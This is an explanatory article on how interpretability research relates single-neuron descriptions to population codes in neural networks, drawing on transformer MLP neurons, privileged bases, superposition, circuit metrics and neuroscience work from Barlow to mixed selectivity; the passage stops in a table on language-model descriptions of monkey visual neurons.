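# Single neurons and population codes in neural networks: can interpretability account for both?

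## The basic ideas: units, directions and population codes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, that govern each step, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in between will stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they stand for. Some researchers look for single neurons, which are individual numbers in a layer, that rise and fall with something nameable, such as a curve in an image or a French word in a sentence. Others look for structure in the joint activity of many neurons. Inside a language model, the twelve months of the year can lie on a circle, a pattern that no single neuron shows. Both kinds of finding come from the same networks, sometimes from the same layer,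 and researchers disagree about how the two are related.

### Neurons in a transformer

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A list of n activations is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in n-dimensional space. Each neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of that vector. A direction is any fixed vector in the space, and its dot product with the activations gives the amount of activation along it. A neuron is therefore the direction along one axis. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one neuron, a direction or some larger structure.

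Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so the residual stream is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

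r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the attention block of layer i, which moves information between token positions, and m(i) is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

The neurons are inside the MLP layer. In the original transformer this layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. Most recent models use a gated version, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced:

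MLP(h) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

The input h is the residual stream after a rescaling step. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU(z) is close to z for large positive z, close to 0 for large negative z, and slightly below 0 for moderate negative z. The hidden layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons.

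Written out neuron by neuron, the formula becomes a plain sum. Neuron j has three weight vectors, one row each of W_gate and W_up and one column of W_down, and

a_j = SiLU(gate_j · h) × (up_j · h)

MLP(h) = a_1 out_1 + a_2 out_2 + … + a_n out_n

Neuron j adds its activation times a fixed output vector, out_j, to the residual stream. The context changes the activation but not the vector. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the neurons of four gated models this way.

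A neuron with gate = (1, 0), up = (0, 1) and out = (0.5, −1) shows how the two input vectors interact. For h = (2, 1), the gate branch gives SiLU(2) = 1.76 and the up branch gives 1, so the activation is their product, 1.76, and the neuron adds (0.88, −1.76). For h = (2, −1), the activation is −1.76 and the neuron adds the opposite vector, (−0.88, 1.76). For h = (−2, 1), the gate branch gives SiLU(−2) = −0.24, so the activation is only −0.24.

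Negative activations are therefore a normal part of what a gated neuron does, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the choice of which activations to call "positive" is arbitrary. Comparing input and output weights in 12 models, they found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to add more of the direction they respond to, while neurons in later layers tend to subtract it. It is harder to say what a gated neuron responds to than what a ReLU neuron responds to, since a ReLU neuron has a single input vector and can only add its output vector. Anyone who looks only at the inputs with the largest positive activations misses what a gated neuron does when its activation is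 negative.

### When the axes matter

Suppose that a layer with two units has activations (3, 0) when the input concerns dogs and (0, 2) when it concerns Tuesdays. Unit 1 responds only to dogs and unit 2 only to Tuesdays. Rotating both points by 45 degrees moves them to (2.12, 2.12) and (−1.41, 1.41). The distance between them is still √13, and measuring along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) recovers the original activations, so any later step that computes weighted sums can do everything it could before. But both units now respond to both topics. Unit 2 is positive for dogs and for Tuesdays, and a researcher who examines the units one at a time would probably give up on interpreting it.

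Whether training could just as easily have produced the rotated version depends on what the network does to the vector next. If the network only multiplies it by matrices, the two versions are equivalent, because a matrix can undo the rotation. They are no longer equivalent if the network applies ReLU to each coordinate, because rotating and then applying ReLU gives a different result from applying ReLU and then rotating. ReLU leaves (3, 0) and (0, 2) unchanged, but it turns the rotated vector (−1.41, 1.41) into (0, 1.41), which shrinks the distance between the two concepts from 3.61 to 2.24.

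Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis when the architecture singles it out in this way. The hidden layer of an MLP has one. In the gated formula, both SiLU and the product ⊙ work coordinate by coordinate, so the layer still computes the same function if we renumber the neurons, flip the signs of a neuron's up and output vectors together, or double one of those vectors and halve the other. A rotation that mixes neurons generally changes the function.

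The architecture gives the residual stream no such axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every component takes input from the stream and adds output to it through matrices. The whole stream can therefore be rotated without changing the function the model computes, provided the matrices that add to the stream include the rotation and those that take input from it include the reverse rotation. When they did this to a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step treats all axes alike, the loss barely changed. So it makes little sense to speak of "neurons" of the residual stream. For the same reason, the MLP layer's output, which is already in residual-stream coordinates, is a different object from the hidden activations that produced it.

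In practice, though, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of the same model had 20 to 60 residual-stream coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should be 3 if features point in arbitrary directions. It was far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and were left suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes as special.

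Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training a model of 12 million parameters with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes, it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The argument from architecture is therefore correct but incomplete, because the training algorithm adds a preference for certain axes. Huge values in a few coordinates still don't show that those coordinates have meanings one can name.

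A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The clearest evidence that it has some effect comes from small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) used activation functions whose privileged directions differed from the neuron axes, in one case with 48 such directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After the network was trained on images, its activations clustered around those 48 directions and showed no preference for the neuron axes.

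A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared the usual tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, with a version that shrinks the whole vector and has no special directions. The two functions agree exactly along the axes. Representations tended to break up into clusters with the usual tanh and stayed continuous with the other version. The networks were tiny, and Bird removed every other source of asymmetry, so the experiments establish a cause of alignment but don't show how strong it is in a language model.

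### A population code with four neurons

Continuous variables cannot have one neuron per value, even in principle. For example, four neurons might respond to an angle, with preferred angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each neuron's activation is max(0, cos(angle − preferred angle)). A neuron's activation as a function of the variable it responds to is called its tuning curve.

| Angle | Neuron 0° | Neuron 90° | Neuron 180° | Neuron 270° |
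| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 210° | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 330° | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each of these neurons has a short and accurate description, such as "fires for angles within 90 degrees of 0, most strongly at 0". But no single neuron gives the angle. The first neuron, for example, fires at 0.87 for both 30 and 330 degrees. We can recover the angle by drawing an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activation, and adding the arrows. At 30 degrees the sum is (0.87, 0.5), which points at 30 degrees. This works for every angle because the first neuron's activation minus the third's is the cosine, and the second's minus the fourth's is the sine. Neuroscientists call this sum a population vector. They call a representation a population code, or distributed representation, when many neurons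 jointly carry the value of a variable.

Crickets have something very close to it. Miller, Jacobs and Theunissen (1991), in *Representation of Sensory Information in the Cricket Cercal Sensory System*, put house crickets in a small wind tunnel, blew air at them from 16 directions and recorded from the cells that carry wind information out of the last ganglion of the nerve cord. Four of these cells respond to weak air currents. Their tuning curves are truncated sine waves with evenly spaced peaks, and together they cover the full circle. The responses are noisy, varying between identical puffs by about 10% at a cell's best direction and about 30% near the edge of its range. Vollmayr, Diepenbrock, Franosch and colleagues (2009), in *How crickets determine the direction of a flow field*, placed the peaks at roughly 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees from the animal's long axis and proposed that the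 four cells form a population vector code. When they applied such a code to simulated sensory hairs, they got a good estimate of an attacking predator's direction.

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, write the general linear readout of a neural population as a sum over neurons, with each firing rate multiplied by a fixed vector of decoding weights. Replacing firing rates with activations and decoding weights with output vectors gives the MLP sum above. If the four model neurons sat in an MLP layer with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the layer would add (cos θ, sin θ) to two dimensions of the residual stream, and this point would move around a circle as the angle θ varied. A researcher looking at the hidden layer could correctly report four cleanly tuned neurons, while a colleague looking at the residual stream could correctly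 report a one-dimensional manifold, meaning a smooth curve along which the network represents a variable.

Removing a neuron from such a code shifts the readout for some angles, rather than eliminating one of four possible answers. If the 0° neuron is silenced when the angle is 30 degrees, only the 90° neuron still fires, so the sum points at 90 degrees and the readout is off by 60 degrees. At 210 degrees, the same removal changes nothing. The damage also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Barrett and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each fire at 150 Hz to represent the value 300. If one dies and the other keeps firing at the same rate, the readout halves. If the other doubles its rate, the readout does not change, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the dead neuron had played no part.

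### Local, sparse and dense codes

Codes differ in how many units are active at once. In a local code, each item has its own unit, so a single active unit identifies it. In a dense code, about half of the units are active for any item, as in the binary codes that computers use for letters. In a sparse distributed code, a small group of units is active for each item, and the groups overlap. With 100 on-off units, a local code can represent 100 items, a code with 3 active units can represent 161,700, and a code with 50 active units can represent about 10^29. But when two items occur together in a dense code, their combined pattern is hard to separate, and an observer can learn almost nothing from a single unit. Sparse codes keep much of the capacity and suffer less from both problems.

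*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two ideas that the word "distributed" covers. In composition, a network represents a red circle by activating something for red and something for circle, and it uses the same "red" for red squares. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal, so they interfere with one another a little. A representation can use both, but using more of one leaves less room for the other. Under composition, interpreters can still read neurons one by one, since "red" and "circle" can each have their own neuron.

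People often confuse superposition, a threat to interpretability, with polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic one responds to a single coherent feature. Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons occur. If a hidden layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to share, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. In the rotated example of dogs and Tuesdays, both units are polysemantic even though there are only two features in two dimensions. Rotating back makes both units monosemantic, which is never possible with real superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and cites work in which polysemantic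 neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features.

An observer can also wrongly judge a neuron to be polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. A neuron that tracks such a concept would seem to respond to unrelated inputs to a person who lacks the concept. A neuron with a broad tuning curve, like the four above, is part of a distributed code but is neither polysemantic nor in superposition, because it responds to one variable over a wide range. If its strongest inputs included both 350 and 20 degrees, the list would look odd only to someone who had not noticed that the variable was an angle.

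### Measuring whether a description is right

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that, according to some researcher, produces a given behaviour. The usual test is ablation: replace the activations of some units with zero, or with their average over a dataset, and see what changes. Arora and colleagues use a grammar task. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Two ratios then grade the circuit:

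Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

Completeness = (m(complement) − m(all ablated)) / (m(model) − m(all ablated))

m(circuit) is the model's score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(complement) is its score with only the circuit ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 4, the model with everything ablated 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3 and the complement 0.85. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8, meaning that the circuit alone preserves 80% of the behaviour. Completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.1, meaning that 10% survives without the circuit. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

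A circuit can score well on one of these numbers and badly on the other. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one of them may be highly faithful while the complement, which contains the other copy, still performs most of the task. Neither number means much without the size of the circuit, because a "circuit" made of the entire model scores a perfect 1 and 0. The results also depend on the type of ablation. Setting units to zero is simpler than setting them to their averages, but it can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, which is one argument for using averages.

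Other methods replace part of the network with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder, for example, approximates each activation vector by a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers measure how close the approximation is using the fraction of variance unexplained, which is its total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the original activations from their mean. If a unit takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on three inputs and the approximation gives 0, 1 and 4, the squared error is 1, the squared distance from the mean is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and the fraction is 0.125. A value of 0 means the approximation is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the mean.

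A copy that is close in this sense can still spoil the model's predictions if the small part it misses matters. KL divergence measures this by comparing the model's next-token probabilities p with its probabilities q after the replacement. It is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), and it is 0 only if p and q are equal. If the model gives "are" 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), about 0.09. Unlike the logit difference in the grammar task, it includes every possible next token.

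### What "reconciled" could mean

At least some structure in neural networks spans many neurons, so the claim that single-neuron and population descriptions are compatible needs explaining. There would be nothing to reconcile if each neuron corresponded to a cleanly interpretable feature, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says would be very convenient. People who claim the two descriptions are compatible can mean quite different things.

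The weakest version is that each description can be derived from the other. This is nearly always true, but it is not very informative. Anyone who knows the rotation in the dogs-and-Tuesdays example can compute the unit activations from the directions or the directions from the units, and the same is true of any reversible change of coordinates, even if the result is unreadable.

A stronger version requires that named units combine by known rules into the population structure. The four angle neurons meet this requirement, because their four descriptions, plus the rule "add the arrows", give the circle. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, make a loosely similar argument about the brain. They point out that individual neurons respond to specific patterns of input in both local and distributed codes, so the two codes use the same mechanism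 and a population should be able to learn either as the task requires. This removes one reason to think the levels conflict, but it doesn't settle whether the neurons of a trained language model have descriptions short enough to be useful, or whether the rule for combining them is as simple as adding arrows.

The most demanding version of the question is the practical one of whether a single method, applied to a real model, can find both the nameable units and the circles without losing faithfulness or readability at either level. A method could split the circle of months into a dozen clearly labeled units and never show that December is next to January. It could also show the circle clearly, but in a replacement network whose predictions differ from the original's. The measures above catch the second failure better than the first. Readability has no equally settled formula. A common way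 to measure it is to write a description of a unit, have a person or another model use the description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs, and score the predictions against the real activations.

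## From single cells to populations in neuroscience and connectionism, 1972 to 2013

Neuroscientists argued over the same question decades earlier, at a time when most of them could record from only one cell or a few cells at once. In 1972 the British vision scientist Horace Barlow made the case for single cells in a paper called "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?". He put it as five "dogmas", which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. In short:

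1. To understand the nervous system, study how cells interact, not anything larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
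5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The fourth dogma matters most here, and people often take it for a stronger claim than it is. Barlow proposed that a scene activates several neurons together, much as a sentence uses several words, rather than one neuron per scene. This is already a population code, but one made of readable parts. His paper criticised the more extreme idea of a single cell for each familiar person, then known as the "grandmother cell". That idea came from a story the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin told in 1969, in which a surgeon removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother and the patient loses the concept of her.

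In a longer version of the first dogma, Barlow held that describing what makes a cell fire, and how it influences other cells, is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. The vision theorist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain watches the cells, but objected that such a description leaves out what the system is computing. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Marr's point with a cash register, which adds numbers but could do so in decimal or binary, with mechanical or silicon parts. Someone could describe every part correctly and still not know that the machine adds.

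### The case for distributed codes

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists modelled thinking with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for distributed codes in a chapter titled *Distributed Representations*, a title Olah's essay later shared. Their argument was about what a network can do with such a code and didn't depend on brain recordings.

Their main example is learning that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed code, the network stores this by adjusting the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes somewhat more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the corrections cancel the earlier changes on the units that all apes share, but the changes remain on the units that distinguish chimpanzees.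 In a local code, adjusting the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalising.

Because overlapping patterns are hard to separate, Hinton and his co-authors gave each role in a sentence its own group of units, one for the agent and one for the thing acted on. They called the result "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They also distrusted how easy local codes are to read. If a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, they warned, a designer's sense of understanding the network from its labelled units may be an illusion.

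Coarse coding was their argument from efficiency. Suppose a network has to locate a point on a square of 30 × 30 small cells. A local code needs 900 units. Units that each respond to a region three cells wide need only 100 to cover the square, and three such layers, each shifted diagonally by one small cell, need 300. Any point then activates one unit per layer, and the three regions overlap in exactly one small cell. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the general rule:

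saving = fine units / coarse units = r^(k−1)

Here k is the number of dimensions and r is how many times wider the coarse regions are. The example has r = 3 and k = 2, so the saving is a factor of 3. In three dimensions it would be a factor of 9 (3,000 units instead of 27,000), and in one dimension there is no saving. Heidenreich gives Hinton's equivalent formula for accuracy, which grows as n × r^(k−1) for n coarse units of radius r, but only as n^(1/k) for a local code.

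Two points get different codes only if the edge of some region passes between them. A line through a k-dimensional space crosses a region of radius r if the region's centre is within r of the line, and the volume containing such centres grows as r^(k−1). Wider regions therefore cut the line into more pieces. They also make it harder to represent two nearby points at once, since the active units no longer show which regions belong to which point. The method therefore works best when the points are sparse.

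Each coarse unit still has an exact description, its region, and units are combined by taking the overlap of their regions. Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, studied codes for which this is no longer true. In a 1986 chapter, he noted that one can describe a network's state by the activations of its units or by the strengths of the patterns present in it. The same kind of equation governs both descriptions if the network is linear, but not if its units are nonlinear. This is an early form of the argument for a privileged basis.

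In 1990 Smolensky showed how to add several patterns together on the same units and still get each one back. Suppose "chimpanzee" is (1, 2), "onion" is (3, 1), the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the other role is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number in an item by each number in its role gives four activations, (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) for the chimpanzee as agent and (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6) for the onion. Their sum is (3, −1, 2, 1). Weighting each pair in the sum by the agent role gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is (1, 2), the chimpanzee. Recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. Every unit carries some of both items, and none has a useful label.

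Also in 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner found something much closer to coarse coding in monkeys reaching for targets in three-dimensional space. Each cell in the arm area of motor cortex fired most for one direction and gradually less as the reach turned away from it. The population vector of these cells, the same sum of arrows as in the cricket example, pointed close to the direction of the actual movement.

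An experimenter who can read direction this way hasn't shown that the brain does so, or that the cells' function is to represent direction. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point out that the activity of motor neurons also varies with speed, muscle force and joint torque, and that these correlations aren't stable over time. Many researchers have since stopped assigning a parameter to each motor cell and now study how the activity of the whole population evolves.

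### Cells that respond to one person

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for the single-neuron view. They showed pictures to eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures, and recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Of 993 recorded units (some of them small clusters of cells), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, object or landmark. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume, and her written name.

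These cells are very abstract, but the experiment couldn't show that they respond to only one person, because each session used only about a hundred pictures. In a sparse distributed code where each item activates a random 1% of cells, a typical cell would respond to about one of them and look just like a grandmother cell. Quian Quiroga and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, and later estimated that each such cell probably responds to between 50 and 150 different things.

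The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that findings like these favour localist models. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he complains that critics attack a version of the theory that nobody holds, in which the brain keeps a neuron ready for a face it has never seen. The theory is about familiar items. David Plaut and James McClelland replied in *Locating object knowledge in the brain* that Bowers took too narrow a view of distributed representations, since some of them also contain highly selective units. That seems right as far as the recordings go, because both theories predict selective cells. Telling the theories apart would require knowing how many other cells respond to the same person and what else each of those cells responds to. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* goes further, accepting that very finely tuned neurons exist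 and asking why that should matter.

Bowers and colleagues later gave a reason why units might become selective, the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose RACHEL activates units 1 and 2, MONICA 3 and 4, JOEY 1 and 3, and ROSS 2 and 4. Then RACHEL with MONICA activates all four units, and so does JOEY with ROSS, so the two pairs are indistinguishable. Using one unit per name removes the ambiguity. According to the University of Bristol, they found that networks which had to keep several words in mind at once learned highly selective units, and suggested that the cortex may do the same to support short-term memory. Smolensky's roles also avoid the ambiguity, but they require more units. Selectivity may therefore depend on whether the task requires several items at the same time.

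### Mixed selectivity

In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory, many cells fit neither description. They respond to combinations of a stimulus, a rule and a planned action, with no apparent pattern. Researchers call this mixed selectivity, and exclusive-or shows why it might be useful to a brain.

Suppose neuron A fires at 1 when a monkey is doing a recall task and at 0 otherwise, and neuron B does the same for a certain object. A downstream cell should fire if exactly one of the two is active.

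| A | B | Product neuron (A × B) | Wanted output | A + B − 2(A × B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout multiplies A by a weight u and B by a weight v, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold t. It fires in the second and third rows only if u and v are both greater than t, and stays silent in the first row only if t is at least 0. But then u + v is also greater than t, so any readout that is right in the first three rows also fires in the last, where it shouldn't. With a third neuron that responds to the product of A and B, the weights 1, 1 and −2 give the right answer in every row.

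A neuron that fires at a rate of A + B would not have helped, because the readout can already compute that sum. Such a neuron mixes A and B linearly, as rotating the dogs-and-Tuesdays example does, and adds no new dimension. The product neuron does add one. Four conditions can be divided into "fire" and "don't fire" in 16 ways, and a linear readout can produce 14 of them from A and B alone, or all 16 if it also has the product neuron.

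Vaccari and colleagues trace the term "mixed selectivity" to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who tested the idea in 2013 on recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and after a delay had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements (the recall task), giving 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One cell responded to object C when it came first, more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded only in the recall task and only to objects that followed C, mostly A and D.

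Rigotti's team first removed ordinary selectivity from the data. They added noise so that, for example, each cell's average response was the same in both tasks, while the differences between individual conditions remained. A linear decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing, though its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and improved as the monkey had more to remember.

They then estimated how many of the 2^24 possible ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear readout could make, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. When they enlarged the population with artificial cells, made by relabelling the objects in real recordings, the dimensionality reached its maximum of 24. With simulated cells that each encoded a single factor, it was less than 8.

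When the monkeys made errors in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, even though both objects could still be decoded perfectly. The fall disappeared once the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of the mixing. This is good evidence linking nonlinear mixing to performance, although nobody manipulated the mixing to see whether errors followed.

Rigotti and colleagues urged neuroscientists to shift attention from easily interpreted cells to mixed ones. Later work makes the contrast less sharp. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues found that random connections only partly explain the mixing in these data. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of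 number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports that monkey prefrontal cortex contains cells selective only for a number or only for a decision, as well as mixed ones.

The labels "pure" and "mixed" may also be unreliable. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some "pure" cells may be mixed cells that nobody has tested with enough variables. The label can also depend on how the experimenter defines the variables. A cell that tracks position counts as purely selective, although position has two coordinates, while a cell that tracks position and context counts as mixed. Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity appear together in He and colleagues' list of topics that neuroscience shares with AI interpretability. They aren't quite the same, though, because a nonlinear mixture can be a single meaningful conjunction. For example, a product neuron like the one in the table can be described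 as "fires for this object in the recall task".

Even when mixing is useful, some cells may matter more than others. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, describe evidence that a small subset of neurons can carry nearly all the sensory information in a recorded population. Averaging over random subsets of cells hides these few informative neurons, because information then seems to grow steadily with population size. Panzeri and colleagues add that sparse and nonlinearly mixed codes can coexist.

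### From tuning to geometry

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, worked out how the two levels of description are related. Let f(θ) be the list of all neurons' average responses to stimulus θ. The distance between two stimuli is then

d(θ₁, θ₂) = ‖f(θ₁) − f(θ₂)‖

The geometry of the code is the table of these distances for all pairs of stimuli. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, one rescales the space first. Tuning curves therefore determine the geometry. As an edge rotates, the responses of two neurons with sinusoidal tuning, a quarter of a cycle apart, trace a perfect circle. The responses of many neurons with broad tuning curves trace something close to a circle. If the tuning curves are narrow, the path bends through many dimensions, and edges that differ in orientation by 30 degrees can be as far apart in the code as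 edges that differ by 90.

The reverse does not hold. Three neurons that each respond to a different one of three stimuli give the patterns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three neurons that each respond to everything except a different one of the stimuli give (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). In both sets, every pair of patterns is √2 apart. A half-turn about the diagonal, followed by adding a constant, turns one set into the other, so no analysis of distances between patterns can distinguish them.

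Kriegeskorte and Wei show that when noise is equal in all directions, the geometry is enough to determine how well any distinction can be decoded. It doesn't determine whether a few selective neurons carry the distinction or many neurons share it. So a researcher who finds a circle in population activity has learned what later stages could extract, but still knows almost nothing about whether the individual cells have simple descriptions, and would need recordings of the cells to find out.

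### Small circuits behind mixed cells

Other neuroscientists have tried to explain mixed responses as the product of a simpler mechanism. Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel's latent circuit model assumes that a few nodes, with activities x, interact through a small set of connections w, and that the many recorded responses y are fixed mixtures of them:

change in x = −x + max(0, w x + inputs)

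y = Q x

Each row of the matrix Q gives one cell's mixture, and the columns are at right angles to one another, so the nodes can be recovered from the cells. Langdon and Engel fit w and Q together and require the small circuit to produce the correct behaviour as well as the recorded activity.

They applied it to artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, trained on a task in which a cue indicates whether to judge the colour or the motion of moving dots. In the fitted circuit, nodes for the current context inhibited nodes for the irrelevant sensory information. Changing the large network's connections in the ways the circuit suggested altered behaviour as predicted, which is stronger evidence than a good fit. They found similar suppression of irrelevant information in monkey prefrontal cortex. The method connects single cells to the circuit by an explicit rule, but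 only the nodes have named roles, and each cell is described by a list of mixing weights.

Individual units in such networks vary in what they respond to. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained 20 recurrent networks on a version of the task with a delay. About 21.6% of units responded to both a rule and a sensory stimulus, 21.8% to both directions of motion and 11.3% to both colours, while others responded to only one variable. Yet three dimensions captured about 92% of the variance in population activity during the cue and the delay. Some of the mixing depends on how units are labelled, since a unit that responds to both red and green could be a colour unit.

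In 2022, Alexis Dubreuil and colleagues investigated when it matters which group a unit belongs to. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, described each unit by its connection weights, and generated new networks by drawing units at random from the overall distribution of weights. The new networks still worked for simpler tasks, so sorting units into types was unnecessary. When a task required different responses to the same input in different contexts, the new networks worked only if the units came from several subpopulations, each with its own weight statistics. Context changed how strongly each subpopulation responded to its inputs, which changed the dynamics of the whole network. On this account, a unit's group can help explain what the network does even though the unit may have no useful label of its own.

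### Matching and describing single cells

Irina Higgins and colleagues found a closer match at the level of single cells. They trained a β-VAE on pictures of faces. This type of network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the image from them. Its training objective penalises the information in the list, which encourages each number to track a separate factor of variation, such as age or gender. They then compared the numbers with recordings from face-selective cells in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Single cells matched single factors better than they matched the units of the alternative models, and the responses of a handful of cells were enough to reconstruct recognisable images of new faces. By Kriegeskorte and Wei's argument, the geometry alone gives no reason to expect this one-to-one match, because a rotated population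 would have the same distances without it.

More recent evidence comes from *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), which describes monkey visual neurons in ordinary language. The researchers studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They screened 1.2 million photographs with a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained to predict that neuron's responses. A language model read detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted response and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It did the same for the 15 lowest if the neuron had enough baseline activity to suppress. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers adjusted the position, size and rotation of these pictures and ran them through the twin.

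The table gives the percentage of neurons whose response to the best picture was in the extreme 5% of responses to natural images. The control applied the same adjustments to random photographs.

| Area and test | Neurons | From description | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4, top 5% | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
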